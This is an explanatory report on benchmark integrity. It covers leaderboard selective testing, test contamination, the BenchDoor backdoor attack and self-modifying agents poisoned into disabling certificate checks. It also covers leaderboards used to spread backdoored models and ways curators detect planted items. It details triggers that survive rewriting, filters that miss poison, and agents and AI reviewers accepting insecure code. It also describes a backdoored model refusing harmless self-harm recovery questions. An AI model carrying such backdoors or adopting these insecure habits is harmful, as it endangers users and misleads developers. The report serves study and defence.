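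Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. To see what such testing could achieve, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The researchers disclose that some of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

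Arena, the operator, replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who can publish only the better score still benefits from the noise. Arena's stronger argument is that new visitors keep voting on a model after its release, and the initial advantage shrinks because their votes had no part in choosing the version. Arena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

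The researchers' simulation suggested much larger gains, though the paper gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, which they had not taken from real results. Some of the gain may also be real, if one version suits the voters better. Arena regards helping developers find that version as a benefit, but Singh and colleagues worry that it rewards models tailored to one website.

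#### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some developers' models far more often than others'. Individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's matchups, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that any developer may test private versions if there is capacity.

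Arena and the researchers gave similar figures for how much of the data went to open models, but they grouped the models differently. Arena put the share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting only 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The researchers gave a separate figure of 29.7% for other models with public parameters, which brings their total to 38.5%.

Access to this data matters because developers can train on it. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI grader instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how far the model would rise on the live site.

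#### Later changes to the rules

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy of 30 April 2026.

| Recommendation | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Only the developer receives the results for unreleased versions |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, subject to capacity |
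| Remove open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such requirement |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List every model removed | A public list records models retired from voting |

Arena also adopted its own safeguards. A developer that wants a score before the public can use a model elsewhere must confirm in writing that the tested version is the one it will release. The site now reports each model's exact rank alongside a rank spread, which shows the best and worst positions the model could plausibly hold. A developer can still test many versions and release only the best, but Arena marks that version's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

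## Poisoned benchmarks that change the systems developed on them

When a developer trains a system on test material, a planted item can affect the system's behavior in ordinary use as well as its score. Agents that revise themselves after each test run can pick up unwanted behavior from such an item without any training.

### How test items reach the training data

Most companies keep their training data secret, but the developers of the open language model Olmo 3 publish theirs. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched a 1% sample of the model's first-stage training text and all the data from later stages. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. The team has since fixed the error.

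The researchers also looked for training examples that differ in wording from a test item but teach the same solution. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming test. Many of these examples were probably written independently of the tests. One MBPP exercise, for instance, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which is a common programming task. The ZebraLogic copies are better evidence that a planted item could end up in training data, because they reproduce the test itself.

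Developers try to remove test items from their training data, a step called decontamination. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several companies' published methods to the matches they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together removed 11% of the CodeForces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Most of these methods look for shared strings of text, which rewording breaks up.

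Keeping such data in can also raise a developer's scores. The researchers estimated that about four in 10,000 training examples match a test item in substance. When they added rewritten test items at that rate, scores on other questions from the reasoning test MuSR rose by 10 to 11 percentage points.

### BenchDoor's two conditions

Wu and colleagues designed an attack called BenchDoor that exploits this incentive. Earlier backdoor attacks were designed to leave a model's ordinary performance unchanged, which hides the backdoor but gives a developer no reason to use the attacker's data. BenchDoor also has to raise the developer's score.

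Let M_base be the model before training on the attacker's data and M_FT the model afterwards. B is the published test, and T is a separate set of inputs that contain the trigger, which the developer never sees. ASR is the attack success rate, here the share of inputs in T on which the model does what the attacker wants. The researchers measure two changes:

Δ_bench = Score(M_FT, B) − Score(M_base, B)

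Δ_ASR = ASR(M_FT, T) − ASR(M_base, T).

The attack succeeds if Δ_bench is above zero and ASR(M_FT, T) is high, although the researchers set no minimum for "high". They report Δ_ASR to separate what the model learned from what it already tended to do.

The attack was run on three tests. Each poisoned item contained the trigger and had the attacker's answer in place of the correct one.

| Test | Trigger | What the backdoored model does | Share of items poisoned |
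|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | Options labelled "(A)" instead of "A." | Chooses option A | 5% |
| TweetEval (the sentiment of short texts) | The text is about AI | Calls it negative | 10% |
| FalseReject (harmless requests on sensitive subjects) | The request concerns recovery from self-harm or safer drug use | Refuses to help | 2% |

The FalseReject attack would do the most obvious harm. Models score well on FalseReject by answering harmless requests, so a buyer would see a model that had become more helpful overall, but the model would turn away people who asked about recovering from self-harm.

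### Five ways for the poison to arrive

Wu and colleagues combined different kinds of attacker control with different training habits to create five scenarios. They tried each scenario on all three tests with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, for a total of 30 configurations. For each scenario, the table gives the two models' score gains in percentage points and the lowest attack success rate among its six configurations.

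| What the developer trains on | What the attacker controls | MMLU gain | TweetEval gain | FalseReject gain | Lowest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data offered for the test | Only that training data | 2 to 4 | 17 to 21 | 36 to 37 | 92% |
| The test itself | The test | 40 to 46 | 49 to 53 | 19 to 22 | 87% |
| The test, rewritten by a language model | The test | 35 to 40 | 33 to 43 | 19 to 20 | 94% |
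| The rewritten test, minus close matches | The test | 35 to 39 | 30 to 42 | 17 to 20 | 90% |
| Training data offered for the test | That training data and the test | 36 to 44 | 42 to 47 | 15 to 30 | 82% |

Scores rose in all 30 configurations, and attack success ranged from 82% to 100%. But where the developer trained on the test or a rewritten copy, whether by cheating or through carelessness, most of the gain came from ordinary leakage. Poisoned items made up only 5% of the MMLU test, so they can account for at most five of the 40 or more points gained by training on it directly. Keeping test data out of development would block these three scenarios.

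It would not block the other two. In the first scenario, an honest developer downloads a training set, checks the result on a clean test and sees a real improvement. The MMLU gain is small, and the gains on all three tests shrank as the researchers increased the share of poison. An attacker who wants developers to adopt the data therefore has a reason to use as little poison as possible.

In the last scenario, the attacker makes a test that a model can pass by using a shortcut. For MMLU, the researchers wrote four equivalent versions of the instruction to answer the question and matched each version to one position of the correct option. A model trained on data with the same pattern can use the instruction to choose the correct option. Both models scored more than 99%. The backdoor examples were only in the training data, so a reviewer who checked the test one item at a time would have found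 sensible questions with correct answers.

### Why some triggers survive rewriting

Rewriting a test with a language model removes some planted triggers but not others. Wu and colleagues tested four triggers on MMLU, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to rewrite the items. The parentheses around the option labels survived every time. When the trigger was a question about AI, the rewritten question was still about AI in at least 99.5% of items. Rare, meaningless strings never survived, and invisible characters survived in 0.8% of items under one condition and in none under the others.

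A rewriting model is meant to preserve a question's meaning and the layout of its options, so it keeps the subject, which is part of the meaning, and the parentheses, which are part of the layout. It can drop a meaningless string or an invisible character without changing the question. When the researchers trained on the original test instead, all four triggers had success rates of 86% or more.

The decontamination step removed any rewritten item that was too similar to a test item. The researchers measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the similarity is

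2L/(m + n),

and the researchers discarded anything that scored 0.7 or more. Take the question "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:05. How long does the journey take?" A rewritten version might be "How many minutes is a rail trip that starts at 14:40 and ends at 16:05?" Each has 15 words, counting a clock time as one, and they share a sequence of six ("a", "at", "14:40", "and", "at", "16:05"). The similarity is 12/30, or 0.4, so the rewritten question stays, along with any false answer attached to it.

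The researchers refilled the dataset after filtering to keep its size and its share of poisoned items constant. Their results therefore show that the poison that survives filtering works, but not how much would remain if a developer filtered the dataset without refilling it.

#### Rewriting compared with fresh synthetic data

*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) seems to contradict these results, but it concerns a different writing task. It reports that less than 0.1% of the training data written by a poisoned model contains the poison, and that poisoning 40% of that model's own training data would not help. A model that writes general training examples is seldom prompted about the attacker's subject, so the backdoor rarely appears, whereas in BenchDoor the model rewrites the poisoned items themselves.

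Poison can also spread without a visible trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to general questions. They deleted every answer that mentioned or seemed to favour the subject. Models trained on the remaining answers still developed the preference, even when another model had paraphrased every answer first. None of the 11 defences they applied to the data reliably stopped this.

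However, a few planted test items could not easily have the same effect. Nearly all of these experiments used fully poisoned datasets, and the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the trained model as well as its data, although their own audits only sometimes found the problem.

#### How many poisoned items the attack needs

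BenchDoor needs more planted items than an attack on a ranking. In the 500-item test, six altered answer keys put B ahead of A, while 5% poisoning would take 25 items. Smaller shares sometimes worked. With Qwen2.5-3B and 1% of the MMLU test poisoned (50 questions), attack success was 56% when the developer trained on four copies of each question. It rose above 92% with four rewritten versions instead, probably because varied examples teach the trigger better than repeated ones.

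On TweetEval, success stayed below 8% in all three scenarios that reused the test, even with 2% of the items poisoned. *Malice in Agentland* describes a similar threshold for agents trained on recorded examples of tool use. Forty poisoned examples had no effect and 80 produced the harmful action 1% of the time, but 100 produced it 97% of the time. A small-scale trial could therefore lead a developer to trust a poisoned dataset.

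### Two filters that looked in the wrong direction

Wu and colleagues tried to find their own poisoned items with two existing methods. Both give each item a suspicion score, and the researchers set the cut-off so that it would wrongly flag at most 5% of clean items.

One detection method measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text, on the theory that tampering makes text less fluent. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned MMLU items and none from the other datasets. The poisoned inputs had lower perplexity than the clean ones. On TweetEval their median was 59, compared with 233 for clean items, presumably because a machine wrote the poisoned texts about AI and people wrote the tweets.

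The other method trains the model on the suspect data and then measures its loss, which is high when the model assigns the recorded answer a low probability. The model learned the items with the trigger more easily than the rest, even though false answers should be harder to learn. This is probably because every item with the trigger has the attacker's chosen behaviour as its answer.

The researchers summarise each method by its AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned item looks more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

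| Test | Perplexity | Loss | Perplexity, reversed | Loss, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.414 | 0.029 | 0.586 | 0.971 |
| TweetEval | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| FalseReject | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.916 | 1.000 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others, since reversing the order turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x. Wu and colleagues say only that filtering in the opposite direction may help. On these datasets, unusually low loss would have identified the poisoned items almost perfectly. But a developer would have to know to look for it and would first have to train a model on the poisoned data. An attacker who expected this check might choose less uniform answers.

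### Weaker results with preference training

The 30 configurations all used supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce a recorded answer. Developers also train models on pairs of responses, one marked as better. Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of such pairs so that the response marked as better criticised AI unprompted. Scores on an ordinary helpfulness test still rose, but attack success reached only 30% for one model and 7% for another.

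Both models had learned the poisoned preference. They gave the attacker's response a higher probability than its alternative in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs, up from 7% or less. But this kind of training compares two responses with each other, so a response can become ten times as likely as its alternative and still be much less likely than everything else the model might write.

The researchers ran each configuration once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. Thirty gains out of thirty are unlikely to be luck, but the smallest, 2.3 points on MMLU, might differ in another run. They also had no evidence that a higher score would persuade a real developer to adopt the data. Reputation and company policy matter too, and an unknown supplier may be at a disadvantage.

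### Agents that rewrite themselves

A self-modifying agent attempts a set of programming tasks, reads the record of its failures, and changes its own tools or instructions, but not the language model inside it. Roesner and Kohno compare this to an attack that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. In that attack, someone alters a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software, so that it puts a backdoor back into itself even when people rebuild it from clean source.

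The researchers tested three published agents: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. Their main poisoned benchmark contained five tasks that required a program to fetch data from a website over a secure connection. Such a program normally checks the site's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site. The benchmark's servers presented certificates that no recognised authority had issued, so a program could pass only by turning the check off.

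Turning off the check can be legitimate on a company's internal servers, so the tasks did not look malicious, but it becomes dangerous if the agent starts doing it generally. To test for this, the researchers gave each revised agent ten new tasks involving ordinary public websites, ran each task three times, and counted the solutions that skipped the check.

| Agent | Language model | Insecure solutions after the poisoned benchmark |
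|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs |

Agents that had practised on a clean version of the benchmark wrote no insecure solutions. The contaminated agents also skipped the check in larger tasks where the connection was incidental, such as installing a software package or looking up a city's coordinates. They did so in 10 to 15 of 15 attempts, depending on the agent and on whether the task mentioned a secure connection.

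As a safeguard, SICA has three AI reviewers consider each proposed change. They approved the insecure instruction and raised objections only about complexity and testing. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it. The reviewers asked only for simpler guidance, and the instruction stayed.

#### Where the attack failed

The Darwin Gödel Machine resisted the attack until the researchers changed its instructions. The original instructions were to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials the system never wrote the kind of reusable code the attack needs. The researchers rewrote the instructions to encourage such code, a change a real attacker could not make. Even then, the attack worked with only one of three language models. With gpt-oss-120b, the agent built an insecure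 tool in one of two runs but never used it.

Most of the researchers' attempts to plant other security flaws also failed. They dropped three of their first five types after preliminary tests on the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, because the agent either made the mistake anyway or proposed a safe version of the tool. A fourth type, a hidden command that reveals every record in a database, appeared in 12 of 30 solutions in one run on that agent but did not spread in SICA or Hyperagents. The agents treated it as a peculiarity of the benchmark.

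The certificate check was a better target because the code for skipping it is familiar and causes no visible fault on an ordinary website. The researchers applied this lesson in a benchmark on signed data tokens, which a program should verify before trusting their contents. The three contaminated agents skipped verification in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 solutions. Another benchmark, on loading configuration files, fully succeeded on the modified Darwin Gödel Machine but led the other two agents only to a less dangerous shortcut.

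#### Persistence after clean tests

The researchers then took one contaminated version of each agent and let it keep revising itself on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were insecure.

| Next benchmark | Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned one again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Its clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security test with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
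| A custom test that penalised skipping the check | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean version didn't help because a program that skips the check still works on a site with a valid certificate, so nothing pushed the agent to change. The general security test didn't help either. Its certificate task never mentioned a secure connection, so about half the time it didn't trigger the bad habit, and the agent passed without unlearning it.

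Only the custom test worked, and the researchers could write it because they knew what they had planted. It removed the insecure instruction completely from Hyperagents. In SICA it left a milder version that applied only to unrecognised certificates, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine the insecure tool remained alongside a new, safe one.

#### Which defences helped

The Darwin Gödel Machine's preference for general improvements seems to have been the most effective protection, although its designers didn't intend it as a security measure. Roesner and Kohno caution that they changed agents and language models together, so they can't be sure the instructions made the difference.

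Adding a security reviewer to SICA's committee helped after a delay. The reviewer first accepted the insecure change because a strict check would fail the benchmark, and half of the solutions to new tasks were then insecure. At the next revision it required programs to try the secure connection first, and all the solutions were safe. Letting the reviewer veto changes regardless of benchmark scores might have worked sooner. Ordinary code-scanning software should also catch an instruction this blatant, though perhaps not a subtler flaw.

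Giving the tasks security-related names worked less reliably. It prevented the token flaw, but Hyperagents still turned off the certificate check in a function called "secure_fetch".

The experiments ran each combination only once or twice, and every task in the benchmark pushed towards the same flaw. Nobody has tested whether five such tasks would have any effect among several hundred ordinary ones. The three agents are research prototypes, and Roesner and Kohno know of no production software written by them.

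### Leaderboards as a way to spread malicious models

To spread a malicious model through a leaderboard, an attacker has to give it a hidden behaviour and a high rank at the same time. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* describes a way to do this in training, by minimising a weighted sum of four penalties:

L = c_poison ℓ_poison + c_util ℓ_util + c_bench ℓ_bench + c_deanon ℓ_deanon.

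They are high when the model fails to show the hidden behaviour, does badly on ordinary tasks, misses its target on the leaderboard's test, or is hard to tell apart from its rivals. The attacker sets the weights, c, to suit the leaderboard. For example, the last weight can be zero if the leaderboard has no voting.

An attacker does not need to aim for a perfect score, which might attract attention. If the top three models have losses of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on a public test, an attacker who wants second place can aim for a loss between 0.7 and 0.8.

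The researchers built six such models and calculated where each would have ranked. They submitted none of them.

| Type of model | Hidden behaviour | Rank before | Rank after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Adds a phishing link to summaries of product reviews | 59 | 27 | 90% |
| Text | Gives children's poems American themes | 59 | 39 | 83% |
| Document search | Prefers negative documents about a chosen brand | 57 | 26 | 98% |
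| Document search | Prefers documents that contain a chosen link | 57 | 34 | 94% |
| Speech | Sounds sleepy when it names a chosen brand | 15 | 20 | 99% |
| Images | Adds a company's logo to pictures of boys | 6 | 4 | 97% |

The large rises came from training on public test questions. The text models were trained on 198 science questions and only 100 poisoned examples. The speech leaderboard kept its reference recordings secret, and the poisoned model dropped five places to 20th, which may still be high enough to attract users. The image result is weaker evidence because the researchers had to assemble their own leaderboard.

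An attacker can also train a model to be easy to recognise on voting sites. The researchers trained the text models to open with a harmless phrase such as "product summary:" and almost never misidentified a model in local simulations.

Download figures suggest that many people would install a model from an unfamiliar source. In May 2025 a compressed version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, uploaded by an individual, had 304,000 downloads, almost as many as the original's 316,000. Modified versions of other models accounted for about 38% of all downloads of text models on Hugging Face. The figures don't show how many users chose a model because of its rank.

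The nearest real case is a fake repository that briefly topped Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) identifies it as an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. It copied the original's description almost word for word and included malware that stole information from Windows computers. According to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*, the fake reached first place within 18 hours, and most of its 667 likes came from automated accounts.

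The trending list measures popularity rather than test performance, and the attackers poisoned neither a benchmark nor a model's training. There is apparently no confirmed case of a developer picking up a backdoor from a benchmark, or of an attacker using a high test score to spread a backdoored model.

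## How curators can find planted items

No single check catches every kind of planted item. A curator normally starts by comparing files, which takes little effort, then checks the people who supplied the labels, and finally looks for odd patterns in the systems' results.

### Versions and checksums

A single hash of a file shows that the file has changed but not where. A curator who stores a hash for every item can list which questions, answers and test programs differ between two versions. Keeping a second copy elsewhere also helps. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) put the dataset for *CrackedPDFs* on Hugging Face and archived it separately at Zenodo, a repository for research data. Someone who stole their Hugging Face token could change only the Hugging Face copy.

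Comparing versions shows edits made after the first release but not anything an attacker planted before it. Curators can also overlook a false correction in a large update. For example, a single false correction among the 1,143 repairs to Humanity's Last Exam could have been missed.

A matching hash also doesn't show that the original was correct. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that errors in the mathematics test GSM8K had passed unchanged into later benchmarks built from it. A curator who checked such a copy against its source would find a perfect match because both contain the same errors.

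### Extracted text and the visible page

The most direct way to find an instruction hidden in a PDF is to compare the text that software extracts from the file with the text visible on the page.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a program that searches a document's extracted text for passages that resemble a short list of typical instructions to language models. It then runs text recognition on an image of the part of the page where each passage should be. If the suspicious words are missing from the image, they are probably hidden. The check doesn't depend on how the words were hidden, and it worked on every method Murray tried, including white text, tiny text, text beyond the edge of the page and altered fonts.

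Murray ran the program on all 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025. It flagged three, all of them false alarms. It also found the hidden instruction in each of 113 real documents, mostly CVs and preprints. This second result probably overstates how well the program detects hidden instructions, because Murray had found many of those documents by searching the web for stock phrases, some of which are also on the program's list.

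A PDF's extracted text can differ from its page even when no text is hidden. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) catalogues 25 ways to create a mismatch between the two. A font can draw one letter while the file records another, and software can read two columns in the wrong order. A timetable in a test could therefore show an arrival at 16:05 while the system under test receives 16:50. PhantomLint would probably miss this, because a clock time doesn't resemble an instruction. A safety filter in one text-extraction program blocked only three of the 11 ways of hiding text and none of the other mismatches.

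Checking every page as an image is slow. Liu and Ming measured more than 20 seconds per document for rendering and text recognition, but less than 0.3 seconds for their own scanner, which inspects only the file's structure. The scanner raises more false alarms. It flagged 6.81% of 4,722 academic papers for fonts that could be misread, and all 30 that the researchers inspected at random were harmless products of ordinary typesetting software. They recommend comparing a flagged document's text with the page rather than rejecting the document because of the flag.

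Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained a detector on both the structure of PDFs and their text. It caught 971 of 973 files with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean ones. A guard model that saw only the extracted text caught about a quarter of the files with hidden instructions. But the detector did badly on some hiding methods absent from its training. When the instructions were spelled out as acrostics, it rated the altered file as more suspicious than its clean counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The files were synthetic one-page documents, so results on real essays may differ.

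### Duplicate labels and annotator agreement

A curator can look for false labels by giving each item to two annotators. Suppose ten annotators label 10,000 items this way, each supplying 2,000 labels, and honest annotators agree with each other 95% of the time. If one annotator deliberately falsifies 20 labels and the other annotator on those items disagrees each time, the dishonest annotator's agreement rate falls from 95% to about 94%, and the average for the whole dataset falls by only 0.2 points. Ordinary differences in skill could easily change an annotator's agreement rate by more than that.

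An attacker who behaves honestly on most items evades any measure that averages over all of them. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* simulates such attackers with a "disguise" setting that hides their malicious behaviour.

Breaking the average down can expose the attack. If all 20 false labels are among 100 questions about medicines, the annotator's agreement on that subject falls to 76%. The breakdown works only if the curator happens to divide the data the same way the attacker did. An attacker who falsifies the labels on questions that A answers and B doesn't may leave every subject looking normal.

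A more dependable method is to have an expert settle each disagreement individually. The honest annotators would disagree on about 500 items, and the 20 false labels would bring the list to about 520. By reviewing the whole list, the expert would see every false label, even though those labels had barely changed the average.

Two dishonest annotators can avoid a disagreement by entering the same false label. If the curator randomly assigns each of 10,000 items to two of ten annotators, any given pair shares about 222 items and could falsify any of them this way. Random assignment at least prevents the pair from choosing which items they share.

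### Control items

The curator mixes in control items, which have known answers, without telling the annotators. The curator then checks each annotator's labels against those answers instead of against other annotators' labels, so colluding over labels doesn't help. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of control items should be the square root of the number of labels a person supplies. Someone who labels 2,500 items would get 50 control items.

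Fifty is too few to catch a low rate of errors reliably. An annotator who mislabels 2% of items at random gets all 50 right with probability

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36,

and so has a 36% chance of passing while entering about 50 false labels. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 149 control items. Demanding a perfect score is also hard on honest people, since an annotator with a 1% error rate would fail about 40% of the time. If the curator allows one mistake, 91% of those annotators pass, but so do 74% of those with a 2% error rate.

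The calculation assumes random errors. An annotator who falsifies only labels on medicines will pass all 50 control items if none of them concerns medicines. If the annotator falsifies one medicine label in five, ten control items on medicines would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of catching at least one false label. Control items are therefore most useful on the subjects where a false label would do the most harm.

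*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) lists the properties of good control items. They should look like the real items, their answers should be unambiguous and evenly spread over the options, and no annotator should see them often. The set should also be small, because experts have to write the answers, but this conflicts with the other aims. The paper shows that annotators can recognise the items in a small set by sharing what they have seen.

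Badly designed control items can make bad data look validated. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) reports signs that some paid raters were answering from information stored in the video files instead of watching the videos. With the original control items, raters gave a barely compressed video a score of −1.9 relative to the uncompressed version, although people should hardly be able to tell them apart. With new control items that the file information didn't give away, the score was −0.1. The researchers used the new items to reject 38.8% of submissions. They had also hidden a second set of control items, used only to check the new ones, and the remaining raters passed these 97.5% of the time.

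Simple attention checks, such as asking for the third word on the page, are weaker. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) notes that annotators can easily tell them from the real task. Software can pass them too. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* describes an AI agent that evaded survey-fraud checks 99.8% of the time. An attacker with such an agent could run many annotator accounts cheaply.

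Some evidence suggests that better detectors work. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a test by Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants. Its checker caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Samples of this size can't rule out error rates of about 2%. Prolific was also testing its own product, and the AI tools it tested against may not have been set up to evade detection.

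Preference data is harder to check because a comparison may have no correct answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes testing annotators with comparisons in which one response is clearly better. This catches careless annotators but probably not biased ones, who can answer the obvious comparisons honestly and favour one side on the close ones.

### Items that strong systems get wrong

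Once several systems have taken a test, their results can reveal false answer keys. The simplest approach is to look for items that most systems fail, but this mainly finds hard questions. Item-response analysis, a method from educational testing, also accounts for which systems fail. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of one question that only GPT-5 answers correctly and another that only the weaker GPT-5 Nano does. The two have the same average accuracy but are clearly different kinds of question.

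The table shows the marks of six hypothetical systems on four items from a longer test. The last row gives the correlation between the marks on each item and the systems' overall scores. It is positive when stronger systems are more likely to get the item right and negative when weaker ones are.

| System | Overall score | Easy item | Hard item | Item with a false key | Item with Q's wrong answer as the key |
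|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 92% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 86% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 75% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 61% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T | 48% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U | 34% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 0.70 | 0.79 | −0.64 | 0.44 |

Two of the six systems score on the hard item and two on the item with a false key, so both items have the same average accuracy. Curators can identify the false key from the negative correlation, which arises because P, Q and R know the right answer and lose the mark, while S and U happen to make the mistake recorded in the key.

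The last column shows a planted item that the method misses. Someone has entered Q's wrong answer as the key, so P loses a mark and Q gains one. Because Q is a strong system, the correlation is positive and the item looks like an ordinary hard question. This statistic may therefore fail to detect an attacker who wants to lift the second-best system into first place.

#### Expert review of suspicious items

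Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, tested this approach on nine benchmarks. They began from the common practice of summarising a system by its total score. If that total captures everything the test reveals about a system, the probability that system i answers item j correctly must have the form

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − z_j)),

where θ_i is the system's ability and z_j is the item's difficulty. This is called the Rasch model. Under it, a more able system has a better chance on every item, so the results on any two items should be positively correlated. An item that is negatively correlated with the others breaks the pattern and deserves a closer look.

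For each benchmark, the researchers used each item's average correlation with the rest to select the 50 most suspicious items for review. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions, and a native speaker reviewed a Thai exam. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) were flawed. On GSM8K, the reviewer used the method to find 16 flawed questions that an earlier systematic review had missed.

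The flaws included incorrect answer keys, ambiguous questions and faulty scoring. In one GSM8K item, the scoring software accepted "$7" but not "$7.00", although prices in the question had two decimal places.

The method needs results from many different models, because closely related ones tend to make the same mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and adding new ones every quarter. The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions.

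In one trial, OpenAI's o1 did a first review of 100 GSM8K questions, and people checked its reasoning. When o1 called a question invalid, it was right 98% of the time. But about 28 of the roughly 30 invalid questions had scoring faults and only one had a wrong answer key, so the trial provides little evidence of how well a model would find planted keys.

#### Testing whether the answer key has a ceiling

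Land and Bikel used a more flexible formula:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

Here b is the item's difficulty and a measures how sharply the item separates weak systems from strong ones. The value c is the chance that a very weak system matches the key, and d is the chance that an extremely strong one does. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. If the key is false, stronger systems are less likely to match it, and d falls towards 0.

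The researchers fitted the formula to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the item if the version with d at 0 fit the results better. They applied this method to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 874 items flagged, 81% had either a wrong answer key or no single defensible answer. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key.

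A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models gave an answer different from the key, did nearly as well. Of the top 200 items, 91.5% had a wrong key. A curator could do this ranking in a spreadsheet without a statistician.

These figures are less certain than those from expert review, because another language model, GPT-5.4, made the final judgment on each key after weighing the assessments of several strong models. If all the strong models make the same mistake, they will reject a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may reject it too. Land and Bikel therefore describe the flagged items as a queue for review.

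Items that every system gets wrong need a separate check. They do not distinguish strong systems from weak ones, so Land and Bikel left them out of the main analysis. An attacker who falsifies the answer key for a question that every system can answer would create such an item.

Some sound items also look suspicious, because a test may measure more than one ability and a system that is good at one may be poor at another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) warns that a model can improve on one safety benchmark by getting worse on another. For example, a cautious model might refuse every dangerous request and also many harmless ones, so items that reward answering harmless requests could be negatively correlated with the rest without being faulty.

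#### Why most flagged items are not planted

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when planted items are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 items are planted, and a detector catches 90% of planted items and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags

0.90 × 20 + 0.05 × 9,980 = 18 + 499 = 517

items. Only 18 of them, or 3.5%, are planted, and two planted items escape.

This is consistent with the much higher precision that Truong and colleagues report, because their reviewers counted any real flaw as a success, and unintentional flaws are common in benchmarks. A curator who follows the same procedure may well find hundreds of items worth repairing, of which a handful are planted.

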